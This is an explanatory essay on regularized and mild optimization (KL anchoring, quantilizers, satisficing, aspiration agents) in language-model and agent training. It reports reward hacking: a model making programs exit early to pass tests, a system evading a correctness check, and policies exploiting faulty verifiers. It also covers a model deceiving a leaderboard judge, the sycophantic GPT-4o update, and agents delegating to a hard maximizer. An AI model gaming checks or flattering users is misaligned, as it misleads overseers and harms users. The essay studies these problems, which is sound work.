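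Some training recipes give hard problems extra weight by multiplying GRPO's update by 1 − p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this amounts to maximizing

arcsin √p + √(p(1−p)).

They interpret the second term, which peaks at p = 1/2, as a regularizer that encourages the model to keep exploring other answers. The sum still rises until p = 1, so perfect accuracy remains the best outcome.

### How far repeated sampling goes

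With an exact checker, a developer can keep sampling until an answer passes. On a single problem, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1−p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Progress across many problems is slower because the hardest ones remain. If pass rates follow the density a p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1, the average failure rate for large k is approximately

Γ(1+a) k^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function and the first factor lies between 0.88 and 1. With a = 0.2, a model solves 17% of problems in one attempt, 43% in ten, 63% in a hundred and 77% in a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts removes about 37% of the remaining failures. If every problem instead had a pass rate of 17%, ten attempts would already solve 84%.

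Bradley Brown and colleagues measured such gains in 2024. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems with automatic tests, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. In domains without automatic checks, where a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer, extra samples stopped helping much after the first few hundred.

Repeated sampling helps only if the attempts differ. A model that always gives the same answer gains nothing from 249 more attempts, so hard maximization over the attempts depends on randomness in generating them.

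### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Maximizing a pass/fail reward can remove this variety. Plain gradient training favours answers that are already likely, so the probability gap between a more common correct answer and a less common one grows. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy trained without a KL penalty collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, though the paper's theory assumes a vanishingly small but positive penalty.

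As in the three-symbol example, a small penalty may not be enough when training can't reach every policy. Dymetman compares two policies. One passes 93% of the time and has nearly the same mix of correct answers as the reference. The other passes 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. If these were the only two options, the narrower policy would score higher on the anchored objective at any β below about 0.064.

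In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that language models trained on verifiable rewards solved more problems than their base models in one attempt, but that the base models solved more when given enough attempts. They concluded that training had mostly made existing solutions more likely instead of teaching new ones. A model can lose the ability to solve many problems this way with little effect on its single-attempt score. For example, a base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training reduces that 2% to zero, average accuracy on the problem falls by only two percentage points.

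One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its advantage at every number of attempts. But they used a language model to judge the reasoning, so their check was no longer exact.

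ProRL's results suggest that the outcome also depends on how the model is trained. After long training with a KL penalty and resets, the model solved some problems that its starting model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. On other tasks, including some in mathematics, the range of problems it could solve narrowed. ProRL also used more varied tasks and other ways of maintaining entropy, so the new solutions can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

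The dispute matters most to developers who can run hundreds of attempts and have a checker to find one that worked. For everyone else, single-attempt accuracy matters more, and training clearly improved it.

### When the check can be fooled

Few checks are as exact as they look. In 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training had learned to make programs exit early so they appeared to pass their tests. The same year, Sakana AI announced a system that wrote very fast GPU programs, then found that some had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check.

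Converting answers into a form that a program can compare reliably may introduce errors too. *DAPO* rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for example, the new answer is a + b + c. This avoids mistakes in reading formulas, but (1 + √5)/2 and (2 + √3)/3 both become 8, so a model that derives the wrong one still passes.

A check can also be exact but incomplete. DeepSeek generated tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a three-day trip with no repeated cities and limits on spending. The published rules don't mention travel time, so a plan with an exhausting journey every day could pass. Formal proofs have a similar weakness, because Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not against what its author meant. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which can make a carelessly written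 theorem much easier to prove than the intended one.

Small error rates matter most on hard problems. If a model is right with probability p and the checker accepts a fraction f of wrong answers but every right one, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1−p) f).

| Wrong answers accepted | Model right 10% of the time | Right 1% | Right 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 100 | 92% | 50% | 1% |
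| one in 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| one in a million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

More attempts raise the chance that an answer passes, but they don't improve these shares. The checker gives wrongly accepted answers the same score as right ones, so softer selection doesn't help either, and the developer needs a better check.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that when a model trains against a faulty check, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference but not the direction. For the penalty to guarantee that the policy rarely exploits the check, the reference must rarely exploit it and the divergence must stay small. If the reference exploits the check 0.1% of the time, the policy could exploit it about 13% of the time at a divergence of 0.5 and about 80% at a divergence of 5.

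Anchoring can even preserve an exploit that hard maximization would remove. Suppose the reference solves a problem honestly 1% of the time, always in the same way, and passes with a single trick 0.1% of the time. The anchored policy multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so one in eleven of its passing answers uses the trick, for any β. Under gradient training with no penalty, the honest answer gains share because it started out more common, and the trick gradually disappears. If the trick had started out more common, the honest answer would have disappeared instead.

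## Is regularized optimization mild, or is it better maximization under uncertainty?

Softened methods have beaten hard maximization when a reward was flawed, when other players could adapt and when training got stuck. One might conclude that optimizers do better when they try less hard. A deflationary argument denies this, on three premises:

1. A regularized policy exactly maximizes a modified objective.
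2. The modified objective is a way of allowing for uncertainty, either by Bayesian inference or by preparing for the worst case.
3. Gains from allowing for uncertainty are gains from good maximization, so they don't show any merit in trying less.

If the argument is right, none of the measured gains supports mild optimization. Testing the argument requires a definition of mildness that doesn't assume an answer.

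### Painting one car pink

In *Mild optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking a powerful AI system to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. He lists "regularized optimization" among the alternative names for this idea.

A limited goal doesn't make a system mild. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A plan that succeeds with probability 99.99% ranks above one that succeeds with probability 99.9%, so a hard maximizer would go to extreme lengths for a little more certainty. A satisficer accepts any plan with, say, more than a 95% chance of success. A modest plan can meet that threshold, but so can an extreme one, and so can replacing the satisficer with a maximizer. Yudkowsky therefore wants mild optimization to be reflectively stable, meaning the system would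 not turn itself into a hard optimizer or build one.

Under this definition, the system should stop after one car even if there is no doubt about what its designers want. Mild optimization is therefore different from maximization under uncertainty, although both can lead to the same behaviour.

### Maximizing something else

The first premise is true of KL anchoring, because π* is the only policy that maximizes J. It is also true of a quantilizer, which maximizes expected utility under a constraint, and roughly true of early stopping, which in idealized cases reaches the same solution as an anchor or a ridge penalty. But any policy μ, however little it does, is the only maximizer of −KL(π‖μ). If maximizing some objective ruled out mildness, no system could be mild, not even one that paints one car and stops.

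J is also an unusual objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite it as an average reward in which each answer earns

r(y) + β log ρ(y) − β log π(y).

The last term lowers an answer's value as the policy gives it more often. An ordinary reward depends only on the answer, so some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Dropping the last term turns J into an ordinary objective. The best policy then always picks the option with the highest r(y) + β log ρ(y), which is the most likely option under π*. Carey warns in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that agents that combine reward with resemblance to a reference in this way tend to settle on one action. If the reward for that action is badly wrong, nothing limits the loss.

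### Updating on imaginary approval

For the Bayesian half of the second premise, Korbak and colleagues start from a yes/no event, such as a reader approving an answer, and let exp(r(y)) be its probability. (Rewards must then be zero or negative, which subtracting a constant can arrange when they have an upper limit.) Bayes' rule gives the distribution of answers, given approval:

P(y | approved) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)) / Z.

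This is the anchored policy at β = 1. Training on J moves the model towards this distribution. Statisticians use the same procedure, called variational inference, to approximate distributions they can't compute directly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for systems that act over many steps and notes that the mathematics is the same.

At other strengths, exp(r/β) is the approval probability raised to the power 1/β, so β = 0.1 corresponds to ten independent approvals. Suppose the reference gives two answers equally often, and readers approve one 90% of the time and the other 60%. The better answer has a probability of 60% after one approval and 98% after ten.

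But the developer has only one score, not ten observed approvals. Counting that score ten times also counts any error in it ten times. Weak anchoring to a flawed reward is therefore poor Bayesian practice. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings.

The formula also doesn't describe a maximizer who is unsure of the reward. It gives the probability that an approved answer would be y, not the expected value of giving y. Someone who is 60% confident that A is the better of two answers, and who gains only by picking the better one, should pick A every time.

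Korbak and colleagues reject the idea that anchored training succeeds because it maximizes reward. They argue that a language model should keep producing a range of answers, so maximizing even a perfect reward would harm it. They say that maximizing reward without a KL term leads to degenerate text. They also cite a method that minimizes a divergence, is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and gets results comparable to KL anchoring.

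That last claim no longer holds up well as a general rule. Many developers now train on verifiable rewards without a KL penalty and get accurate models, though the range of answers often narrows. A defender of the deflationary argument can also reply that if developers want variety, a reward that scores one answer at a time is a flawed proxy.

The Bayesian reading does leave room for one kind of mildness. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that developers usually want to condition a model on things that don't call for unlimited reward. Conditioning on the absence of curse words, for example, gives the filtered model, which is the reference model with its failing answers removed. Because the condition is yes/no, pushing further gains nothing once an answer meets it, whatever the value of β.

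### Would a perfect Bayesian need softness?

The best support for the third premise is *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the AI Safety Camp research programme. If an agent has ideal beliefs about how its proxy relates to true value, it should correct its scores and take the maximum. In one of the report's examples, errors are normally distributed but their spread varies randomly between options, so a very high score mostly indicates a noisy option whose expected true value is close to the average. The ideal agent avoids such options by maximizing the corrected scores, without softening its optimization.

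Real agents have only approximate beliefs. An agent that maximizes expected value under those beliefs is still maximizing a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to that proxy too. The team considered soft optimization as a remedy but left the comparison with ordinary Bayesian maximization to future work.

Abram Demski had made a similar objection in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), withdrawing his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning overcomes regressional Goodhart. Bayesian guarantees often assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is unrealistic when the world is far more complicated than the agent's model. Even including the true utility function among the hypotheses may not be enough. Suppose it has a weight of 40%, and the remaining hypotheses agree with one another. One plan scores 0 on the true function and 1 on the others, for a weighted average of 0.60. A second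 plan scores 1 on the true function and 0.3 on the others, for an average of 0.58. The agent picks the first plan, even though its true utility is 0.

One reply to Demski was that this depends on the shape of the true function. If losing something essential is far worse than an ordinary gain is good, the average reflects that. With a true score of −5 instead of 0, the first plan averages −1.4 and the agent rejects it. But the designers have to know about such steep losses in advance and build them into the hypotheses.

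The third premise therefore holds for an ideal maximizer, but limiting optimization may be a sensible way for a real maximizer to respond to errors it can't describe. Quantilization makes this idea precise.

### The quantilizer theorem

Let c(y) ≥ 0 be any harm the utility function leaves out. Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, and that no policy with this guarantee has higher expected utility.

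The first part follows from the limit on how often a quantilizer Q picks any option, Q(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q. Multiplying by c(y) and adding up gives

Σ Q(y) c(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ ρ(y) c(y).

For the second part, suppose a policy π meets this bound for every possible cost. If the cost is 1 on a single option y and 0 on the rest, the bound becomes π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q. The guarantee is therefore equivalent to a cap on every option's probability. Expected utility is highest under these caps when the policy gives the best option as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until the total reaches one. In any other policy, moving probability from a worse option to a better one that is still below its cap would raise expected utility. The optimal policy is therefore the quantilizer, with ties handled in any order.

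Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, because it never makes an option more than n times as likely. The theorem implies that a quantilizer with q = 1/n scores at least as well on the proxy. In the three-option example, best-of-10 averages 0.75 and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 1.10.

An anchored policy also has a cap if the scores have an upper limit. It multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is at most 9.1 in that example at β = 0.8. A quantilizer with the same cap averages about 1.00 on the proxy, compared with 0.42 for the anchored policy. More importantly, a developer fixes the quantilizer's cap in advance, whereas the anchored policy's cap depends on the scores.

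### Choosing q

The theorem also fits the deflationary argument, because a developer can choose q to maximize the guarantee it gives. If the reference's expected hidden cost is at most k, the quantilizer's true average is at least its expected utility minus k/q. The table shows the results of choosing q this way for the three options. The middle row is the case where C is really worth −1, because C then has a hidden cost of 3 and the reference picks it 1% of the time, which gives an expected hidden cost of 0.03.

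| Limit on the reference's hidden cost (k) | q = 0.01 (always C) | q = 0.1 | q = 1 (the reference policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 0.03 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.27 | −25.00 | −1.60 | −0.16 |

Hard maximization has the best guarantee when k is very small, and quantilization does when k is moderate. When every guarantee is negative, Taylor's version of the rule has the agent do nothing, if that option is available and worth zero. A quantilizer tuned this way maximizes its worst-case value.

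Carey considers the case where the omitted considerations can also be benefits. The reference's average then no longer limits the harm a quantilizer can do. Suppose half of the reference's ordinary actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of harm. The average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might sample only from the harmful half. If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the reference has any guarantee. If benefits are unlimited but no action can do more than a fixed amount of harm, either imitation or hard maximization has the best guarantee. Quantilization has the best guarantee when the omitted considerations can only make things worse.

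A developer also has to find k. In 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed using a generalization bound, which limits how wrong a learned model is on average over cases like its training data. The model gives a range of possible true values for each plan, and the bound limits how badly those ranges fit the truth on ordinary plans. The agent then picks the policy whose worst-case value is highest across all value functions consistent with the bound, so a better model lets it optimize harder. The resulting policy is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too uncertain.

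Theoretical bounds on k can be too loose to be useful. For one image classifier that Gillen cites, the bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the estimated error was 1.8%. In the three-option example, a bound nine times too high would turn a k of 0.03 into 0.27, and the agent would do nothing. Testing on held-out plans gives tighter estimates but can miss rare disasters. A sample of 100 plans from the reference has a 37% chance of not including C. The estimate of k would then be zero, and an agent following the rule would always pick C.

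Gillen also acknowledges that such limits tempt developers to bypass them, because optimizing slightly harder always promises a little more.

### A million harmless trades

The cap multiplies when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, and the reference picks both uniformly at random. Quantilizing each choice separately at q = 12.5% earns 1.88 on average, but it can make a pair of numbers 64 times as likely as it is under the reference. Quantilizing the pair as a whole earns 1.67 on average and keeps the cap at eight.

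Taylor gives a more alarming example, in which a program buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades runs the record as a computer program. If the reference buys and sells with equal probability, the trading program can make any single trade at most twice as likely as the reference does. Yet the whole sequence could encode a dangerous AI system.

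A KL penalty summed over all the trades would reflect this, since the divergence of one fixed sequence is a million times log 2, or about 693,000. A high enough score could still outweigh the penalty.

Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization in 2018 to tasks with finitely many states, where the agent's actions influence which state comes next. She assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of costs for the states visited, with later ones discounted. The best policy in the worst case then maximizes

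average reward − η × max [time π spends in a state / time ρ spends there],

where η limits the reference's average hidden cost and the maximum is over all states. If the reference spends 1% of its time on a dangerous road, a policy that stays there all the time pays a penalty of at least 100η. Kosoy proves that a policy of this kind can depend on the current state alone, if discounting is geometric, and that a computer can find one in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

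The assumption about costs is the weak point. If the states describe only prices and shares held, the trading program's dangerous record never appears as a cost. Including the record in the state would fix this but create at least 2^1,000,000 states, far too many to compute with.

### Does the softness fade as knowledge improves?

If softness only compensates for ignorance, the best amount of it should shrink as the data or the objective improves. Early stopping fits this pattern. In the regression example with a true weight of 1, ten times as much data would delay the best stopping point from 693 steps to about 2,400. The best β for KL anchoring was 0.82 when the score for C was wrong and would be zero if the score were exact. Entropy bonuses mostly help while a system is still learning, and developers often remove the randomness afterwards. A quantilizer's best q shrinks along with k.

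The AISC report adds that ordinary training with a constant step size is a soft optimizer, because random sampling of the data keeps the weights moving around the minimum. Shrinking the step size removes this softness too.

All four methods therefore behave like maximization under uncertainty when a developer tunes them for performance. A developer who kept q at 0.1 after learning that the score was exact would be choosing mildness for its own sake, and in the three-option example would give up 0.9 of the 2 points available. But not everyone who favours limits wants them to be permanent. Demski, for example, likes that quantilization permits more optimization as certainty grows.

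A policy that stays random as uncertainty shrinks isn't necessarily mild either. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move with equal probability maximizes a player's worst-case expected payoff, and this remains true however well the player knows the rules.

### Rare options with high scores

Mild optimization is also supposed to avoid extreme solutions. Suppose the reference policy picks a strange plan once in a million tries, and all its other plans score 0. The table shows how often each policy picks the strange plan as that plan's score rises.

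| Score of the strange plan | KL anchoring, β = 0.5 | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.001% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.001% |
| 7 | 55% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.001% |

Entropy regularization over a million options gives the same figures as KL anchoring. So does early stopping, in the idealized case where it is equivalent to anchoring. Only the quantilizer limits the probability of choosing the strange plan regardless of its score.

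The difference remains if we cap the average divergence instead of penalizing it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from its reference, but another policy with the same divergence could pick the strange plan 20% of the time. *Catastrophic Goodhart* showed that when rewards are heavy-tailed, even a tiny divergence allows unlimited proxy reward.

The quantilizer's cap limits only how often it picks a plan. If the strange plan would cause a catastrophe, one chance in 100,000 may still be too high, especially for a system that makes many decisions.

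### Handing the task to a maximizer

If the strange plan is to build a hard maximizer and delegate the work to it, and that plan scores 10, the anchored policy would almost always choose it. The penalty applies to the decision to delegate, and the new system's later choices don't add to it unless the developer counts them as the policy's own. An entropy bonus also leaves out those later choices. Early stopping gives even less protection, because it limits training but doesn't penalize delegation once the system is finished.

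A quantilizer does better than a satisficer if delegating to a maximizer is rare under its reference distribution. MIRI points out that maximizing can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize, since a quantilizer avoids plans that are very unlikely under that distribution. Yudkowsky considers this the key idea of quantilization, though he doubts it is exactly what designers want. If good long-run outcomes are very unlikely without intervention, a quantilizer might deliberately fall short of them.

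A quantilizer's protection depends on how safe its reference is. Engineers routinely hand problems to optimization software, so a reference that imitates them might do so 5% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then do so half the time, and one with q = 0.05 could do so every time. Gillen accepts that quantilizers aren't always reflectively stable and suggests adding a penalty for plans that gain much more power than expected.

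## What does softened optimization cost a developer in competition?

A developer who limits optimization has to sell the product against rivals who may not limit theirs. Limiting optimization can worsen performance, add computing time and require work to find a good setting. These drawbacks vary independently, so a method that adds almost no computing time can still make the product worse.

### Computing time

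Quantilizers and best-of-n use extra compute for every answer. If a developer knows the score that marks off the top fraction q of the reference policy's output, a quantilizer can draw answers until one reaches that score, which takes 1/q draws on average. At q = 0.1, a service that gives a million answers a day has to generate and score about ten million. Best-of-n takes exactly n draws. Both methods need fewer draws when selection is softer. A quantilizer at q = 0.1, for example, needs a tenth as many as one at q = 0.01. But a model trained to score highly needs only one draw per answer.

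KL anchoring adds to the cost of training. The developer uses a second model, the reference, to compute the probability of every answer, and usually keeps that model in memory. A reference with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. The developer no longer needs the reference after training, so answers cost no more than they would without the KL penalty.

Gradient regularization adds little time to each update. In the test by Ackermann and colleagues, it added 90 milliseconds, which lengthened each round of generating answers and updating the model by about 1.2%.

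Training time can depend more on the number of steps than on how long each step takes. In three repetitions of the AlpacaFarm experiment, 1.5B models with gradient regularization reached their early stopping point after 22.1, 8.5 and 17.3 minutes, while those with a KL penalty took 29.9, 41.1 and 19.8 minutes. The paper reports no times for unregularized training in this experiment, so these figures compare only the two regularizers. On GSM8K, a 0.5B model trained with gradient regularization and a 1.5B judge did as well as an unregularized model with a 4B judge, and training took 84 minutes instead of 88.

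### Finding the setting

Tuning a regularizer can take far more computation than applying it, because each strength a developer tries needs its own training run. Trying five strengths takes five times the computation of trying one. A developer can search with a small model and reuse the best strength, β, on a large one, but that value may not carry over, because the same β affects strong and weak reference policies differently. The developer also has to measure each run's true performance, which may mean paying people to judge answers.

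Some methods need less tuning than others. In their mathematics experiments, Ackermann and colleagues chose a cautious strength for gradient regularization based on their earlier work, and the method still beat both the KL penalty and no regularization.

### Up to the peak and beyond

Suppose true performance rises as a developer strengthens regularization from zero, reaches a peak and then falls. A developer who cares only about winning customers has reason to add regularization up to the peak, because it improves the product. Competition will therefore lead developers to use as much regularization as safety requires, unless safety requires going past the peak. In that case, developers who do so will be at a disadvantage because their products will perform worse.

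The best regularization strength depends on the task and the method. Many developers dropped the KL penalty for problems with exact checks, which suggests that the best strength there is often close to zero. But Ackermann and colleagues found that gradient regularization helped even when a program checked the answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 1.5B model reached a final accuracy of 57.6% with it and 54.8% without it. The model trained without it got worse at hard questions after the first 250 steps. In categories that the initial model solved 20% to 40% of the time, its accuracy fell from 39.0% to 37.6% by step 1,000, while the regularized model's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 41.8%.

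A small step past a smooth peak loses little reward, because the curve is nearly flat there. The curves that the founding study of overoptimization fitted to gold reward give a rough estimate of the loss. For reinforcement learning, the earlier formula gives the share of the largest gain that remains at a given divergence. For best-of-n, that share is √m (2 − √m), where m is the KL divergence divided by its value at the peak.

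| KL divergence relative to the peak | Gain kept, reinforcement learning | Gain kept, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| half | 95% | 91% |
| a quarter | 85% | 75% |
| a tenth | 68% | 53% |
| a hundredth | 33% | 19% |

By these curves, a developer could halve the divergence by giving up 5% to 9% of the gain, but a tenfold reduction would mean giving up a third to a half. The table doesn't measure safety. Nobody has measured how much less often a model does something dangerous at half the divergence, and even a small divergence allows rare extreme choices.

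Ackermann and colleagues measured the effect of too much regularization more directly. They trained a 1B Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, using four versions of gradient regularization at four strengths. The standard version computes its second gradient from answers the model has already generated. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Version | Strength 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
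| standard | 48.7 | 58.4 | 55.5 | 47.6 |
| reweights the reused answers | 52.2 | 49.4 | 54.6 | 42.9 |
| generates new answers | 53.0 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 39.3 |
| applies to all the model's weights | 48.9 | 49.1 | 53.6 | 47.0 |
| average | 50.7 | 51.6 | 53.1 | 44.2 |

Each entry comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. But the strongest setting did worst in every version, and its average was about 9 points below the best. In a separate experiment with a 0.5B Qwen model, stronger regularization made the reward model more accurate on the policy's own answers. A developer may therefore have to choose between a more reliable reward and a higher win rate.

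Harm to people other than customers is one reason why safety may call for more softening than the peak. In the three-option example, suppose the scores of 0, 1 and 2 measure exactly what customers value, but C also does 3 units of harm to others. A developer who always picks C earns 2, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which picks C one time in ten, earns 1.10. If the developer has to pay for a share s of the harm, through fines, lawsuits or a damaged reputation, the two policies earn

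2 − 3s and 1.10 − 0.30s.

The quantilizer is more profitable for a developer than hard maximization only when s, the share of the harm the developer pays for, is above one third. A developer who pays for none of the harm loses 0.90 per decision by switching to the quantilizer, even though the switch would leave customers, the developer and outsiders 1.80 better off in total.

### Quantilizers on a grid

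Evidence on agents designed to stop short of the maximum comes from small experiments. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tested agents on a grid where most tiles gave a reward of 0.1 and one, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9. A simulated fault made another tile appear to give 1 when its true reward was 0. The paper's quantilizer explores every tile, then picks one at random, with equal probability, from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays on it. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns which actions bring the most reward, and the softmax version chooses actions more randomly.

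| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the faulty tile. The quantilizer earned far more true reward than Q-learning in most settings and about as much of the flawed observed reward. If the tile had really given a reward of 1, an agent that chose evenly between it and a single goal tile would have lost only 0.05 on average.

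With one goal tile, no tile had an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three thresholds should select the same two tiles and earn about 0.45. The measured averages differ by much more than chance would explain, so something else, perhaps incomplete exploration, must have affected the agent's choice.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a guarantee that puts a price on caution. Suppose at most a fraction f of states have faulty rewards, the agent can stay wherever it likes, and good states are common, in the sense that at least a fraction 1 − δ of states pass any threshold δ. At most f/(1 − δ) of the passing states are then faulty, so the agent's average true reward is at least

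δ (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The guarantee is highest when the threshold δ is 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in a thousand may be faulty, the best threshold is 0.968 and the guarantee is 0.938. If no state turns out to be faulty, the agent has given up at most 0.032 out of a possible 1. If 4% of states may be faulty, the guarantee falls to 0.64 and the most the agent can give up rises to 0.20. The grid didn't meet the conditions, because most of its tiles gave only 0.1.

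Computation is the larger obstacle. Everitt and colleagues call their agent "extremely inefficient" in its use of data, memory and computation. It has to visit every state before choosing. A more general version, for tasks where an agent can't stay in one place, starts by estimating the value of every policy. Even a task with 25 tiles and five actions has about 3 × 10¹⁷ deterministic policies.

### Agents that aim for a fixed amount

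*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* (Dumas and Heitzig, 2023) tested agents that try to earn a set amount on average. Asked for ten apples, the agent should harvest ten on average, whereas a satisficer may harvest any number from ten upwards. The agent hits its target by choosing randomly between actions. If one action is worth 4 and another 10, and the target is 5, it picks the second action one time in six.

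In tasks with many steps, the agent also has to decide how much to aim for after each action. The simplest rule subtracts the reward the agent has just received from its target. But the remainder may be out of reach, for example if the agent wanted 10 and has already earned 15 in a task with no way to lose reward. A more careful rule rescales the target to lie between the least and the most the agent expects it can earn from the new state.

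The agents did well at choosing repeatedly among slot machines with different payouts, but they did poorly in more complex settings. Even an improved version performed poorly on a simple grid where the agent had to walk to an exit. These results are preliminary and come from a two-month internship.

Its most useful finding is that an agent with a target needs accurate values, whereas a maximizer only has to rank the best action first. Suppose the agent underestimates both of the actions above by half, valuing them at 2 and 5. A maximizer with the same estimates still picks the better one. The agent with a target of 5 now always picks the second action too, because it thinks that action is worth exactly 5, and so it earns 10 as a maximizer would.

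Underestimates of this kind were common early in training. In two of the environments, the agents that supplied the upper and lower limits had settled on their final behaviour after 100,000 steps, but their estimates were still too low. The rescaling rule matched the simple subtraction rule only after a million steps. Aiming for a fixed amount can therefore require much more training than maximizing, as well as giving up reward by design.

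### Thresholds for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) limits only part of the optimization of a language model. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes a main reward, such as helpfulness, minus a KL penalty, while requiring other rewards, such as harmlessness, to reach a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 rated about 90% of answers harmless when their harmlessness score was above −12, on a scale from −36 to 0. Raising the score much further therefore has limited value, although a developer may not accept one harmful answer in ten.

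On one safety dataset, with 7B models and GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of an earlier method that maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. SITAlign kept harmlessness at the chosen threshold, but the earlier method was more harmless. Raising the threshold made SITAlign's answers more harmless but reduced their helpfulness, which was the main goal.

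SITAlign requires no further training but can use a lot of computation for each answer. At every position, it considers ten possible next tokens and estimates each reward for each candidate by completing the answer. With two rewards and one completion per estimate, it generates 20 completions for each token in the answer, or 2,000 for a 100-token answer.

The main reward has no upper limit, so SITAlign isn't a mild optimizer of its main goal. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether the thresholds reduce overoptimization.

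No one appears to have measured at large scale how much performance a quantilizer or an agent with a bounded aim loses. Experiments with gridworlds, bandit problems and 7B models don't show how much a leading commercial system would lose on long tasks under such a limit.

### What do customers reward?

The argument from the peak holds only if customers reward true performance. Many choose a model by its leaderboard rank or a short trial, which are also proxies. Among models fully trained on the same reward from the same reference, the one with the weakest anchor has the highest proxy score. If a leaderboard ranks these models by that score, customers who pick the top one always pick the one with the weakest anchor. This is in effect best-of-n over developers, and it can undo the softening most developers chose. A policy that deceives the judge can top such a leaderboard, and the Llama model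 that praised its own refusals nearly did.

Pursuing approval too hard backfired on OpenAI in April 2025. The company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it also supported delusions and destructive ideas, and that users, AI experts and former executives had objected.

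Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate it instead of improving its answers. The model overoptimizes a proxy, human approval. OpenAI uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

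The update also failed by OpenAI's own standards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its published specification for model behaviour has a section against sycophancy. Yet the usual commercial tests didn't stop the release. OpenAI acknowledged that users in small pre-release trials seemed to like the model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

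OpenAI had to withdraw a product that it said 500 million people used each week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to change its training methods and system prompts. None of these accounts gives a figure for lost customers or revenue.

They also don't show that stronger regularization would have prevented the problem. OpenAI blamed the choice of feedback, and a KL penalty doesn't correct a reward that favours flattery. The training may not have been the whole cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, and to have found differences that could explain some of the flattery.

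Flattery was also unusually easy for customers to detect because it appeared in their own conversations, and the developer heard about it within days. If a model instead harms outsiders, or harms its users too slowly for them to notice, the developer bears less of the damage.
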